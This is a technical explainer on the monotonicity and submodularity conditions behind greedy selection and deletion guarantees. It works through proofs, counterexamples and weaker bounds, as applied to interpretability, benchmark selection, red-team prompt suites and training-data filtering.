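# Monotonicity and submodularity assumptions in greedy methods for AI safety and interpretability

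## Greedy selection and the two properties behind its guarantee

Greedy selection is a simple way to choose a small set from a large collection. It starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the item that improves the set most, until the budget runs out. Greedy deletion starts with everything and removes items. Researchers in AI safety and in interpretability (the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs) use both. They pick out the parts of an image that explain a classifier's decision, the components of a neural network that produce a behaviour, the benchmarks to run on a new model, the red-team prompts (inputs written to provoke a failure) to keep in a test suite, and the training examples to discard.

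Papers on greedy methods often include a proof. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cuts an image into regions, adds them one at a time, and states a theorem that the chosen regions score at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best score any set of the same size could reach. The theorem doesn't require searching every set, but it applies only if the score is monotone and submodular and follows a convention about the empty set. Because these properties belong to the function being maximized, the same greedy procedure may have a guarantee in one paper but not in another.

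### Set functions and marginal gains

A method's ground set is the set of items it chooses from. A set function assigns a number to every subset of the ground set, such as the number of distinct failures that a set of red-team prompts reveals. A greedy method's objective f is the set function it maximizes. An item v's marginal gain is the change in the objective from adding v to a given set S, or f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S). If a prompt reveals three failures and the prompts already in the set reveal two of them, its marginal gain is one.

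Four words describe how marginal gains behave:

- A function is monotone if adding an item never lowers its value. The failure count is monotone, since a further prompt cannot undo a discovery.
- A function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an item's marginal gain never grows as the set it joins grows. In symbols, f(A ∪ {v}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {v}) − f(B) whenever B contains all of A and v is outside B. A rewording of a prompt already in the set tends to add little, because it reveals mostly the same failures.
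- A function is supermodular if it has increasing returns, so that an item's marginal gain never shrinks as the set grows. Take two network components, one of which computes a signal that only the other can use. Restoring either alone does nothing, and restoring both brings the behaviour back.
- A function is modular if each item contributes the same amount whatever else is in the set. A data filter that gives every training example its own harm score, and treats the harm of a set as the sum of the scores, assumes a modular function.

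Many objectives are none of these over their whole range, because some items are redundant with each other while others are complementary (worth more together than separately).

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) measures diminishing returns from rephrasing harmful requests. The study put each request to language models in five phrasings with the same meaning and counted the requests that drew an unsafe answer under at least one of them. A single phrasing exposed 53% of that total, averaged over the five phrasings and the models. Two exposed 73%, three 85% and four 93%, so the second to fifth phrasings added 20, 12, 8 and 7 points. Returns had to diminish because a count of distinct items found is submodular whatever the data. The data determine only how quickly they diminish, and the paper cautions that this curve describes only its five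 phrasings, not a wider population.

Terminology varies in a way that can mislead. Chen and colleagues write monotonicity into their definition of a submodular function, so their theorem mentions submodularity alone. Under the usual definition the two properties are separate and a function can have either without the other. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compares several objectives for one task, choosing a few benchmarks from which to predict a model's scores on all the others, and they fall on different sides of the line:

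- Facility location credits every benchmark with its correlation to the best proxy among the selected ones, and adds up the credits. It is monotone and submodular, since a new pick helps only where it beats the best proxy so far.
- Explained variance measures how much of the variation in all the scores a regression on the selected benchmarks accounts for. It is monotone, but not submodular. Suppose one benchmark measures reasoning mixed with verbosity and another measures verbosity alone. The verbosity benchmark is useless by itself for predicting reasoning, yet beside the mixed one it becomes valuable because the regression can subtract it.
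- Mutual information measures how much the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones. It is submodular, but a set and its complement always have the same value. The value is therefore zero for no benchmarks and zero again for all of them, and it must fall somewhere in between unless it is zero throughout.

Knowing that a method "selects benchmarks greedily" is thus not enough to say whether it has a guarantee.

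### The 63% theorem

A small example shows how greedy selection works and how it can miss the best set. Suppose we can choose two of three red-team prompts and want to reveal as many distinct failures as possible.

- Prompt A reveals failures 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- Prompt B reveals failures 1, 2 and 3.
- Prompt C reveals failures 4, 5 and 6.

Greedy selection takes A first, for a gain of four failures. With A in the set, B adds only failure 1 and C adds only failure 6. If the tie goes to B, the selected pair covers five failures, while B and C together cover all six. A is the best single prompt, but it is not in the best pair because it overlaps with both B and C.

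Checking every pair is easy with three prompts, but exhaustive search becomes impractical for larger ground sets. The knowledge test MMLU, which is among Smola's data, has 57 subjects, and finding the best five by exhaustive search means comparing about 4.2 million sets. Greedy selection computes only 275 marginal gains. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if an objective f is monotone and submodular and has value zero on the empty set, greedy selection of k items reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value that any k items can reach. This approximation guarantee is 75% for two items, 70% for three and 65% for ten. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, but never below it.

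The proof takes five steps. Write S* for a best set of k items, and S_i for the greedy set after i picks.

1. Adding the greedy picks to the best set does not lower its value: f(S*) ≤ f(S* ∪ S_i). This line uses monotonicity.
2. Start from S_i and add the items of S* one at a time. The total rise, f(S* ∪ S_i) − f(S_i), is their joint gain. Each item joins a set that contains S_i and perhaps more, so it adds at most what it would have added to S_i directly. The joint gain is therefore at most the sum, over the items v in S*, of the separate gains f(S_i ∪ {v}) − f(S_i). This line uses submodularity.
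3. Greedy selection takes the item with the largest marginal gain, so no separate gain exceeds the next greedy gain, f(S_{i+1}) − f(S_i). There are k items in S*, and the sum is at most k times that gain.
4. Together these lines give f(S*) − f(S_i) ≤ k × [f(S_{i+1}) − f(S_i)]. Every greedy pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best value.
5. The gap before any pick is f(S*), because the empty set has value zero. Each pick leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of it, so after k picks at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains. That number is always below 1/e.

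The third step also relies on monotonicity. Items of S* already in the greedy set have a separate gain of zero, so fewer than k items may contribute to the sum. The bound of "at most k times the next gain" is then guaranteed only if the next gain is not negative, which monotonicity ensures.

In the prompt example, k is 2 and the best value is 6. The first pick must close at least half of the six-failure gap, and A closes four. The second pick must close at least half of the remaining two, and B closes one. Greedy selection therefore reaches 5, or 83% of the best value, compared with the theorem's guarantee of 75%, or 4.5.

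Without monotonicity, adding the greedy picks to the best set can lower its value, so the inequality f(S*) ≤ f(S* ∪ S_i) used in the proof may be false. Without submodularity, the joint gain can exceed the sum of the separate gains. The two components that restore a behaviour only as a pair each have zero gain alone, so the greedy rule does not favour picking either. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) notes that if the separate gains fall short of the joint gain by a limited amount, a weaker guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) holds, where the submodularity ratio γ measures the shortfall.

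The same argument applies when greedy selection picks more items than the set it is compared with. After m picks, at most e^(−m/k) of the gap to the best set of k items remains. A team that keeps 2k prompts therefore gets at least 86% of the coverage of the best suite of k prompts, and one that keeps 5k gets at least 99%.

Two cautions apply to any such percentage, even when both properties hold. First, the convention about the empty set matters, because adding a positive constant to the objective pushes every ratio towards one without changing any choice. If 94 is added to each count in the prompt example, the empty set already reaches 94% of the best value. A version of this problem arises in Smola with entropy, an objective whose gains are never positive. Smola obtains a bound only after an arbitrary upward shift, and the bound weakens as the shift grows. Second, the objective is usually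 a surrogate objective, a computable function standing in for what the user cares about. Smola's guarantees apply to a score computed from estimated correlations between benchmarks, not to the accuracy of the predictions for new models.

### Why no efficient method guarantees more

*A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e, about 63%, by any fixed margin. The result concerns max k-cover, the prompt problem at any size, in which the task is to choose k sets whose union contains as many points as possible. An algorithm counts as efficient here if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. P ≠ NP is still a conjecture. In November 2026, *I've been drinking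 wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists have treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

An older result doesn't rely on the conjecture and instead limits how many times an algorithm may evaluate the objective. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) studied methods that try every possible starting set of q items and complete each one greedily. Plain greedy selection is the case q = 0. When selecting ten items, moving to q = 1 raises the guarantee from 65% to 69% and multiplies the work by roughly the size of the ground set. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that no algorithm with the same order of computation can guarantee more. In the three-prompt example, q = 1 means trying each prompt as the first pick, which finds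 B and C.

These results describe the worst case over all monotone submodular objectives, and greedy selection can do much better on particular ones. For a modular function it is optimal, because it takes the k largest contributions. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the intermediate cases using curvature, κ, which ranges from 0 for a modular function to 1 for a submodular function in which some item can lose its entire value to redundancy. The guarantee is (1 − e^(−κ))/κ, so greedy selection achieves at least about 79% of the optimum when the curvature is 0.5. It can do better still on individual data sets. Smola found greedy selection much closer to the optimum than the theorem requires, which can be detected by computing bounds for the specific instance.

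### Minimality by greedy deletion

The other common claim is that a set is minimal. The user fixes a condition and wants a small set that meets it. In circuit discovery, the search for the part of a neural network responsible for some behaviour, the condition might be that the part's outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of the whole model's. Greedy deletion starts from the whole ground set and goes through the items in some order, removing each one if the condition still holds without it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) observes that many circuit discovery methods are based on this procedure.

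"Minimal" can mean several things, and Hadad and colleagues keep them apart:

- A set that meets the condition is locally minimal if removing any single item breaks it.
- It is subset-minimal if no proper subset also meets the condition.
- It is cardinally minimal if no other set that meets the condition has fewer items.

A cardinally minimal set is always subset-minimal, and a subset-minimal set is always locally minimal. Neither implication runs backwards. (Some papers use a still weaker notion, quasi-minimality, which asks only that at least one item be indispensable.)

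Hadad and colleagues illustrate the differences between local, subset and cardinal minimality with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six components. The component v1 outputs x2. Both v2 and v3 output x1. Both v4 and v5 output the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and v6 always outputs 0. The network combines all six by exclusive-or, in which equal values cancel in pairs, so the result is x2. A circuit is any selection of components, and it must still produce x2 for every input when its components are combined. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} does this because v2 and v3 cancel. It is locally minimal because removing v1 leaves 0, and removing v2 or v3 leaves an x1 that is no longer cancelled. But it is not subset-minimal, because v1 alone also works. The circuit {v2, v4} is subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal, because it has two components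 and {v1}, the only cardinally minimal circuit, has one.

A yes-or-no condition is monotone if, whenever a set meets it, every superset does too. If the condition is monotone, a single pass of greedy deletion yields a subset-minimal set, which can be proved by contradiction.

1. Let C be the set that the pass returns. The whole ground set meets the condition, and the pass never removes an item unless the condition survives, so C meets it as well.
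2. Suppose a proper subset C′ of C also meets the condition. Pick an item c that is in C but not in C′.
3. At some moment the pass tested c and kept it. Call the current set at that moment D. Then D without c failed the condition.
4. The pass only ever removes items, so D contains all of C, and D without c contains all of C′.
5. Since C′ meets the condition and the condition is monotone, the larger set D without c must meet it too. That contradicts the failed test, so no such C′ exists.

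Only the fifth step uses monotonicity, and the proof cannot get past that step without it. In the toy network, where monotonicity fails, a deletion pass that starts from all six components removes only v6, whatever the order, because every other single removal changes the output. The pass therefore returns five components, although v1 is a working circuit by itself. When the pass tests v5, for example, the remaining set fails even though it contains v1, because the unpaired v4 outweighs v1.

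A parity condition is a simpler example of the same failure. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) contrasts the condition "the set has at least K items", which is monotone, with "the set has an odd number of items", which is not. A deletion pass on 101 items under the parity condition keeps all 101, although any single item would satisfy the condition. Such work comes from automated reasoning, where researchers use minimal sets over monotone conditions to find the source of a contradiction. *The Sets of Power* (2024) lists deletion among the standard algorithms and connects minimal sets to logical explanations of a classifier's output.

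Without monotonicity, a single pass may not even give a locally minimal set, because later deletions can make a component removable after the pass has kept it. Hadad and colleagues also describe a version that repeats the pass until nothing changes. This guarantees local minimality for any condition, but the computation required can grow with the square of the number of components. Repetition is unnecessary for a monotone condition, because local minimality and subset-minimality are then equivalent.

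The deletion result does not depend on submodularity, and it does not guarantee a small set. The condition "reveal all six failures" is monotone, and a deletion pass that starts from A, B and C removes A regardless of testing order, leaving B and C, the smallest possible suite. If we add three narrower prompts, the order of testing affects the outcome. D reveals failures 1 and 2, E reveals 3 and 4, and F reveals 5 and 6. A pass that tests A, B and C first removes all three and ends with D, E and F, a suite that is subset-minimal but one prompt larger than necessary.

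Greedy selection can also look for a small set by adding items until the condition holds. To cover n points, it needs at most about ln n times as many sets as the smallest cover, or roughly seven times as many for a thousand failures. Feige proved, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, that no efficient algorithm improves on this factor in general. The resulting set may still not be minimal. Greedy selection takes A, B and C to cover six failures, although B and C would be enough. A deletion pass afterwards removes A.

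### What each use needs

The claims differ across the five uses. For prompts, *ProbeLLM* (2026) proposes an objective that counts the failures found in each failure mode (a recurring pattern of error) only up to a cap. Once a mode reaches its cap, further failures in it add nothing, so the objective is monotone and submodular as long as the assignment of failures to modes stays fixed. But ProbeLLM chooses each test based on earlier results, and the 1978 theorem as stated does not cover that setting.

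Work on training data mostly scores examples one at a time. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) keeps examples that score at or below a threshold. Li and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, describe a ranking method by He and colleagues that compares each example's effect on the model's parameters with that of known harmful and known safe examples. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples chosen this way raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 chosen at random. The ranking clearly finds dangerous data, but its top 100 examples form the most dangerous set of 100 only if a set's harm is the sum of its examples' individual harms, with no duplicates and no examples that do damage only in combination.

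| Use | Items | Objective or condition | Property the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions (Chen and colleagues) | Regions of an image | Sum of four scores: model confidence, variety among the regions, match with the target, and loss of that match when the regions are absent | Monotone and submodular function, for the 1 − 1/e bound |
| Circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Neurons or convolutional filters | Circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full model's | Monotone condition, for subset-minimality after one pass |
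| Benchmarks (Smola) | Benchmarks | Facility location: correlation of every benchmark with its best selected proxy | Monotone and submodular function, for the 1 − 1/e bound |
| Prompts (*ProbeLLM*) | Test cases | Failures found, up to a cap for each failure mode | Monotone and submodular function, for any claim that a greedy choice from a fixed pool is near-optimal |
| Training data (*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*) | Fine-tuning examples | Harm, scored example by example | Modular function, for any claim that the worst-scoring examples form the worst set |

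## What remains of the guarantee when a property fails

If an objective lacks a property that the 63% theorem requires, the theorem's worst-case guarantee no longer applies. The greedy procedure still runs, and the set it returns may be excellent or terrible. How much of the guarantee remains depends on which property fails and by how much.

### Complementary items

If items a and b are worth 0.1 each alone and 1 together, and item c adds 0.15 to any set, a greedy method that picks two items takes c first, because 0.15 is more than 0.1. It then adds a or b for another 0.1. The total is 0.25, while a and b together are worth 1.

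The proof breaks at its second step, where submodularity kept the joint gain of the missing items below the sum of their separate gains. Here a and b add 1 jointly to the empty set and only 0.2 separately. In 2011 Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe turned this shortfall into a number, the submodularity ratio γ. For any set S and any group Ω of further items, divide the sum of the separate gains by the joint gain. The smallest ratio over all choices of S and Ω is γ, so that always

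Σ_{v in Ω} [f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S)] ≥ γ × [f(S ∪ Ω) − f(S)].

γ lies between 0 and 1 for a monotone function and equals 1 exactly when the function is submodular. The worst group in the example is the pair a and b, with a ratio of 0.2/1, so γ is 0.2.

When the proof includes γ, each greedy pick closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap instead of 1/k. After k picks, at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the gap is left, which is never more than e^(−γ). The guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is 18% in the example. Greedy selection reaches 25% there.

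Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, sharpened this guarantee with a second number, the generalized curvature α. It measures redundancy, in that adding other items never cuts an item's marginal gain below 1 − α times its earlier value. For a submodular function, α is the curvature κ from the previous section, and for a supermodular one it is 0. The combined guarantee for a monotone objective is (1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ)), which tends to γ as α goes to 0. The three-item function is supermodular, so its guarantee rises from 18% to 20%.

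| γ | Guarantee at α = 1 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 0 | Picks that guarantee 63% of the best k items (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% | k |
| 0.5 | 39% | 44% | 50% | 2k |
| 0.2 | 18% | 19% | 20% | 5k |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No bound |

Low curvature improves the guarantee a lot when γ is near 1 and hardly at all when γ is small. At γ = 0 the guarantee is zero. This happens when two network components restore a behaviour only as a pair, since greedy selection will pick any third component with a tiny gain of its own before either of them. Bian and colleagues showed that the bound for a fixed k is tight by constructing, for every α and every positive γ, a function on which greedy selection can do exactly as badly as the bound allows.

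Still, a low γ is a poor predictor of a bad result. If c's contribution in the example is 0.05 instead of 0.15, the ratio is still 0.2 and the guarantee is still 20%, but greedy selection now takes a or b first and then the other, which adds 0.9 and makes the selection optimal. A low ratio shows that the ground set contains complementary items, but not whether the greedy rule will choose something else instead.

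Bian and colleagues' experiments support this on problems small enough for exhaustive search. One objective was to reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters, and this reduction is monotone but not submodular in general. On 14 records of Boston housing data, greedy selection came close to the optimum, and the submodularity ratio, computed only along the greedy path, was close to 1. On random linear programmes, this ratio ranged from about 0.15 to 1, and curvature was near its worst value, α = 1. With a ratio of 0.15 and α = 1, the formula guarantees only 14% of the optimum.

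Two changes to the greedy method can recover some of the lost protection with modest extra computation. The first is to pick more items than are in the set one wants to match. *Robust Maximization of Non-Submodular Objectives* (Bogunovic, Zhao and Cevher, 2018) uses the general form of the bound, 1 − e^(−γl/k) for l greedy picks against the best k items, which gives the last column of the table. The second is Nemhauser and Wolsey's method with q = 1, which tries every item as the first pick. This solves the three-item example, because b is worth 0.9 once a is chosen, but it would fail on three items that are valuable only when all three are chosen.

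Other selection rules have their own versions of the bound:

- Stochastic greedy looks at only a random sample of candidates at each step. Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity*, proved that its expected value is at least 1 − e^(−γ) − δ of the optimum, where a smaller δ requires larger samples.
- Ranking the items by their separate values and keeping the top k guarantees only γ/k. Even for a submodular function that is 10% at ten picks, because the ten best-scoring red-team prompts may be rewordings of one prompt.
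- An additive measure of the violation is sometimes easier to interpret. If no marginal gain ever grows by more than ε as the set grows, greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the optimum minus kε. With a best value of 1, ten picks and ε = 0.01, that leaves 53%. In the three-item example b's gain grows from 0.1 to 0.9, so ε is 0.8 and the bound is negative.

### When γ is known in advance

Computing γ exactly means checking every pair of sets, which is infeasible for a large ground set (a later section covers estimates from data). For one family of objectives, though, *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that bounds γ from below. These objectives score a choice of features for a statistical model. The model has one coefficient per feature, and a function l measures how well a vector of coefficients fits the data.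 The value f(S) is the best fit achievable when only the features in S may have non-zero coefficients, minus the fit with all coefficients at zero. Explained variance in regression is an example of such an f.

The bound depends on how sharply l curves. Let m be a lower limit on its downward curvature over all sparse changes of the coefficients, and M an upper limit when only one coefficient changes. Let G be the sum of the squared slopes of l along the coefficients of the candidate features, measured at the best fit on the current set.

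1. Because l bends down at least as fast as m, freeing all the candidates at once gains at most G/(2m).
2. Because l bends down no faster than M along any one coefficient, freeing each candidate separately gains at least its own squared slope divided by 2M. These separate gains add up to at least G/(2M).
3. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives γ ≥ m/M.

In linear regression with standardized features, M is 1 and m is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrices of the feature sets involved. For just two features with a correlation of 0.8, m is 0.2. The formula therefore gives the weakest guarantee when features are strongly correlated.

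Such bounds can be very loose. Bian and colleagues derived a similar one for their uncertainty objective. For 14 identical data points, with prior and noise variances of 1, it guarantees only that γ is at least 1/210. The true γ is 1, because repeating the same measurement has diminishing returns.

The argument for m/M does not carry over to a neural network whose inputs or components are masked. In the regression problem, every set gets its own refitted coefficients. The second step of the argument depends on this, because it bounds each feature's gain from below by the gain from a well-chosen step along its coefficient. Masking runs a fixed network once, without refitting, and each item is either fully present or fully absent.

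The two-item score 0.5x + 0.5y − 0.5x² − 0.5y² + 0.9xy shows the difference between optimizing x and y freely and masking them. The function is concave, with m = 0.1 and M = 1. If x and y may take any value, the best score is 0.125 with either item alone and 2.5 with both. The submodularity ratio γ is the sum of the single-item scores divided by the joint score, 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, which equals m/M. Under masking, x and y can only be 0 or 1, so each item alone scores 0 and the two together score 0.9, which makes γ 0. The bound fails here even though the score is concave, and a deep network's output can't be assumed to be concave in its mask. A paper that cites the m/M result for a masking objective has therefore not bounded γ.

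### Items that lower the value

Greedy selection has no constant-factor guarantee on submodular objectives that aren't monotone. Suppose a set's value is its size, unless it contains item a, in which case its value is 2. This function is submodular because an item's gain never rises as the set grows. Any other item adds 1 to a set without a and nothing to a set with a, while a adds 2 minus the size of the set it joins. The function isn't monotone, since adding a to a set of more than two items lowers its value. With ten picks, greedy selection takes a first, because a adds 2 and any other item adds 1. No later pick adds anything, so it ends with a value of 2, while ten items without a are worth 10. With k picks, greedy selection gets 2/k of the best value, and this fraction approaches zero as k grows. The bounds in γ and α don't apply here because they also assume monotonicity.

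The proof fails at its first line, f(S*) ≤ f(S* ∪ S_i), because adding item a to the ten ordinary items lowers their value from 10 to 2.

Here again, greedy selection can still do well without the guarantee. If sets that contain *a* are worth 0.9 instead of 2, the function is further from monotone than before, but greedy selection never picks *a*, and it scores 10.

A mild violation of monotonicity weakens the guarantee only slightly. *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022) measures how close a function is to monotone by the largest number r such that enlarging a set always preserves at least a fraction r of its value. For a non-negative submodular function, greedy selection guarantees r(1 − 1/e) of the optimal value. If adding items never removes more than a tenth of a set's value, r is at least 0.9 and the guarantee is at least about 57%.

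When a function severely violates monotonicity, a small change to the greedy algorithm restores a constant-factor guarantee. Random greedy, which *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2014) credits to Buchbinder and colleagues, finds the k items with the largest marginal gains at each step and adds one of them at random. If fewer than k items have a positive gain, dummy items with zero gain fill the list. For a non-negative submodular function, the selected set has an expected value of at least 1/e (about 37%) of the optimum, and the algorithm runs as fast as plain greedy selection.

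Random selection restores the proof step that fails without monotonicity. After i picks, each item is in the selected set with probability at most 1 − (1 − 1/k)^i. If f is non-negative and submodular, the union of this set and the optimal set S* therefore has expected value at least (1 − 1/k)^i f(S*). The rest of the proof uses this bound in place of f(S*) and gives an expected approximation ratio of at least (1 − 1/k)^(k−1), which is never below 1/e.

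In the blocking example with a hundred ordinary items and ten picks, random greedy chooses item a with probability 1/10 at the first step. At the second step, a ties with the ordinary items, so its chance is again at most 1/10. After that, a is no longer among the ten best candidates. The expected value is therefore at least 0.81 × 10 + 0.19 × 2, or about 8.5. There is little reason to avoid random greedy when monotonicity is in doubt, since *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* (2021) notes that it keeps the 1 − 1/e guarantee on monotone functions. Its drawbacks are that the output varies from run to run and the guarantee applies to the average result.

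Double greedy is a better method when there is no size limit. It keeps two sets, one that starts empty and one that starts with every item, and goes through the items once. For each item, it compares the gain from adding it to the first set with the gain from removing it from the second, then picks one of the two changes at random, with probabilities proportional to the gains (a negative gain counts as zero). At the end the two sets are the same, and their expected value is at least half the optimum. With item a and ten ordinary items, if double greedy considers a first, adding a gains 2 and removing it gains 8. It therefore discards a with probability 0.8 and scores 8.4 on average, compared with an optimum of 10.

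One half is also the best guarantee an efficient algorithm can achieve when there is no size limit. With a size limit, the best known guarantee was 0.401, from *Constrained Submodular Maximization via New Bounds for DR-Submodular Functions* (Buchbinder and Feldman, 2023). In October 2026, *Geometry-Dependent Online and Offline Approximation for Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (Aggarwal and Lu, 2026) raised it to 4/9, about 0.444, minus an arbitrarily small constant. The new guarantee improves as the limit k grows relative to the number of items n. It is about 0.46 when k is a tenth of n, 0.48 when k is a quarter of n, and 0.5 when k is at least half of n.

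They also proved that no algorithm with polynomially many evaluations can guarantee more than about 0.4704 for every size limit. *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (Feldman and Kuhnle, 2026) had independently reached a bound of 8/17, which is only slightly higher. For users who need the same output every time, *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses no randomness. These methods are far more complicated than random greedy, which remains the natural first choice.

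All of these constants require the objective to be non-negative, and Feldman and Kuhnle point out that no constant fraction is possible otherwise. An objective that subtracts a penalty for cost or overlap can easily go below zero, and adding a constant to make it non-negative inflates the percentage, as the previous section described.

### Noisy evaluations

Often the objective is monotone and submodular in principle, but the method uses only an approximation of it. In *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, Horel and Singer (2024) asked how large the error may be. They call a function F ε-approximately submodular if there is a submodular function f such that F(S) is within relative error ε of f(S) for every set S. They also assume that f is monotone and zero on the empty set. The errors can be adversarial within this bound.

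Greedy selection of k items tolerates an error ε well below 1/k. If ε = δ/k, it reaches at least 1 − 1/e − 16δ of the best value of F. A more exact formula gives a stronger guarantee, which for ten picks is 65% of the best value with no error, 54% with an error of 1%, 30% with 5% and 17% with 10%.

An example adapted from theirs shows how a small evaluation error can make greedy selection fail badly. There are five strong items worth 2 each, many good items worth 1 each and many weak items worth 0.001 each. The true values add up, so the true function is modular, which is the most benign case. The evaluation is exact except when a set contains all five strong items and exactly one good item. It then leaves out the good item's value and gives about 10 instead of 11, an error of 9%. Greedy selection first takes the five strong items. After that, a good item appears to add nothing, while a weak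 item appears to add 0.001, so greedy selection takes a weak item at every later step. After 100 picks, its set is worth about 10.1, while five strong and 95 good items are worth 105.

Horel and Singer proved that if the error may be as large as n^(−1/2+β) for n items and some fixed β between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm that makes polynomially many evaluations can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum. Their construction hides a randomly chosen set of valuable items. Any set the algorithm tries contains close to the expected share of them, so the permitted error is large enough to make the returned value depend only on the set's size. For coverage functions, such as counts of distinct failures, the same result holds at errors of n^(−1/3+β).

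If the true function has curvature c and evaluations have a relative error of at most ε, taking the k items with the best separate scores guarantees at least (1 − c)((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))² of the optimal value. With c = 0.5 and a 10% error, that is 33% for any k. When evaluations are unreliable and items overlap little, this simple ranking therefore has a better worst-case guarantee than greedy selection.

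Worst-case error is a pessimistic model, and Hassidim and Singer (2016) compared it with random noise in *Submodular Optimization under Noise*. Two kinds of randomness need to be distinguished.

If each evaluation of a set draws fresh noise, as when a language model answers differently on each run, averaging repeated evaluations solves the problem. But the number of repetitions per set grows with 1/ε², and greedy selection needs ε to be well below 1/k. Doubling the number of picks k therefore roughly quadruples the repetitions needed for each set.

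Averaging repeated evaluations does not help if the noise is consistent, meaning that evaluating the same set again returns the same wrong value, as happens with a fixed test set or a fixed learned scorer. Hassidim and Singer showed that plain greedy selection then fails even if the noise on each set is independent and uniform within ±ε. They also found modified versions that come arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e for a monotone submodular function by averaging the scores of many related sets when comparing candidates, so that the independent errors cancel.

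The theorem requires that errors on sufficiently different sets be independent, that their distribution not have too heavy a tail, and that the ground set be very large. The version for large k requires k, the number of items selected, to be at least 3,168 × log log n / ε². For n = 1,000 and an accuracy of ε = 0.1, this minimum is more than 600,000, but k cannot exceed 1,000, so the theorem does not apply. Independence is also doubtful, because a scorer that misjudges one set tends to misjudge similar sets in the same direction.

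When evaluations are off by a few per cent and the method makes dozens of picks, the 63% figure should not be quoted. The selection may still be good, because real errors seldom line up as badly as they do in the example.

### Objectives learned from samples

Sometimes the user cannot evaluate chosen sets and has only a record of past sets and their values. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) studies this setting for coverage functions, an especially well-behaved class of objectives. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum on these functions when it can evaluate any set. Polynomially many samples are also enough to learn a model that predicts the value of most new sets from the same distribution almost exactly. Even so, no algorithm can guarantee more than a 2^(−Ω(√log n)) fraction of the optimum from polynomially many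 samples, whatever distribution they come from and however long the algorithm runs. This fraction falls towards zero as n, the number of elements to choose from, grows.

Suppose that 90 of 100 red-team prompts reveal the same failure, and each of the other ten reveals a unique one. The user knows only the score of each prompt, which is always 1, and the score of the full suite, which is 11. Although these scores are exact, the user can't tell from them which ten prompts reveal the unique failures. Ten prompts chosen at random would find about two failures on average, while the best ten would find ten. If the user could also score pairs, greedy selection would find those ten prompts, because the other 90 add nothing to each other.

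The general proof relies on a similar way of hiding the information. Small samples look alike whether or not their items are valuable, and large samples contain enough "masking" items that those items alone cover everything. A model trained on such samples can predict very well and still be useless for finding the best set, which resembles none of the samples.

For monotone submodular functions with curvature c, Balkanski and colleagues obtained (1 − c)² of the optimum, up to a vanishing term, by estimating each item's average marginal gain to a random sample. That is 64% at c = 0.2 but only 4% at c = 0.8. The impossibility result covers only passive data, so it does not apply to a team that can run new evaluations as the selection proceeds.

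### A guarantee for the wrong function

In the last failure, the theorem still holds, but the method maximizes a function g that differs from f, the function the user cares about. The function g is monotone and submodular, its evaluations are exact, and greedy selection reaches a fraction c of its best value.

Suppose g and f never differ by more than δ on sets of the permitted size. Let S be the greedy set and O the best set for f. Then

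f(S) ≥ g(S) − δ ≥ c × g(O) − δ ≥ c × f(O) − (1 + c)δ.

The error counts twice, once for the set greedy selection returned and once for the set it should have found. If c = 0.63 and the best target value is 0.8, the guaranteed value is 0.34 (43% of the best) with δ = 0.1, but only 0.02 with δ = 0.3. For relative errors, Horel and Singer give the corresponding factor c(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which lowers the guarantee from 63% to 52% when the error is 10%.

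The inequality requires only that the surrogate objective neither overestimate S by much nor underestimate O by much. Average accuracy on random sets establishes neither condition. Maximization favors sets with high surrogate scores, and some of those scores are high because the surrogate is wrong. Accurate parameters are not enough either. Balkanski and colleagues point to models of how information spreads through a network, where small relative errors in the weights can put the model's best set far from the true best set.

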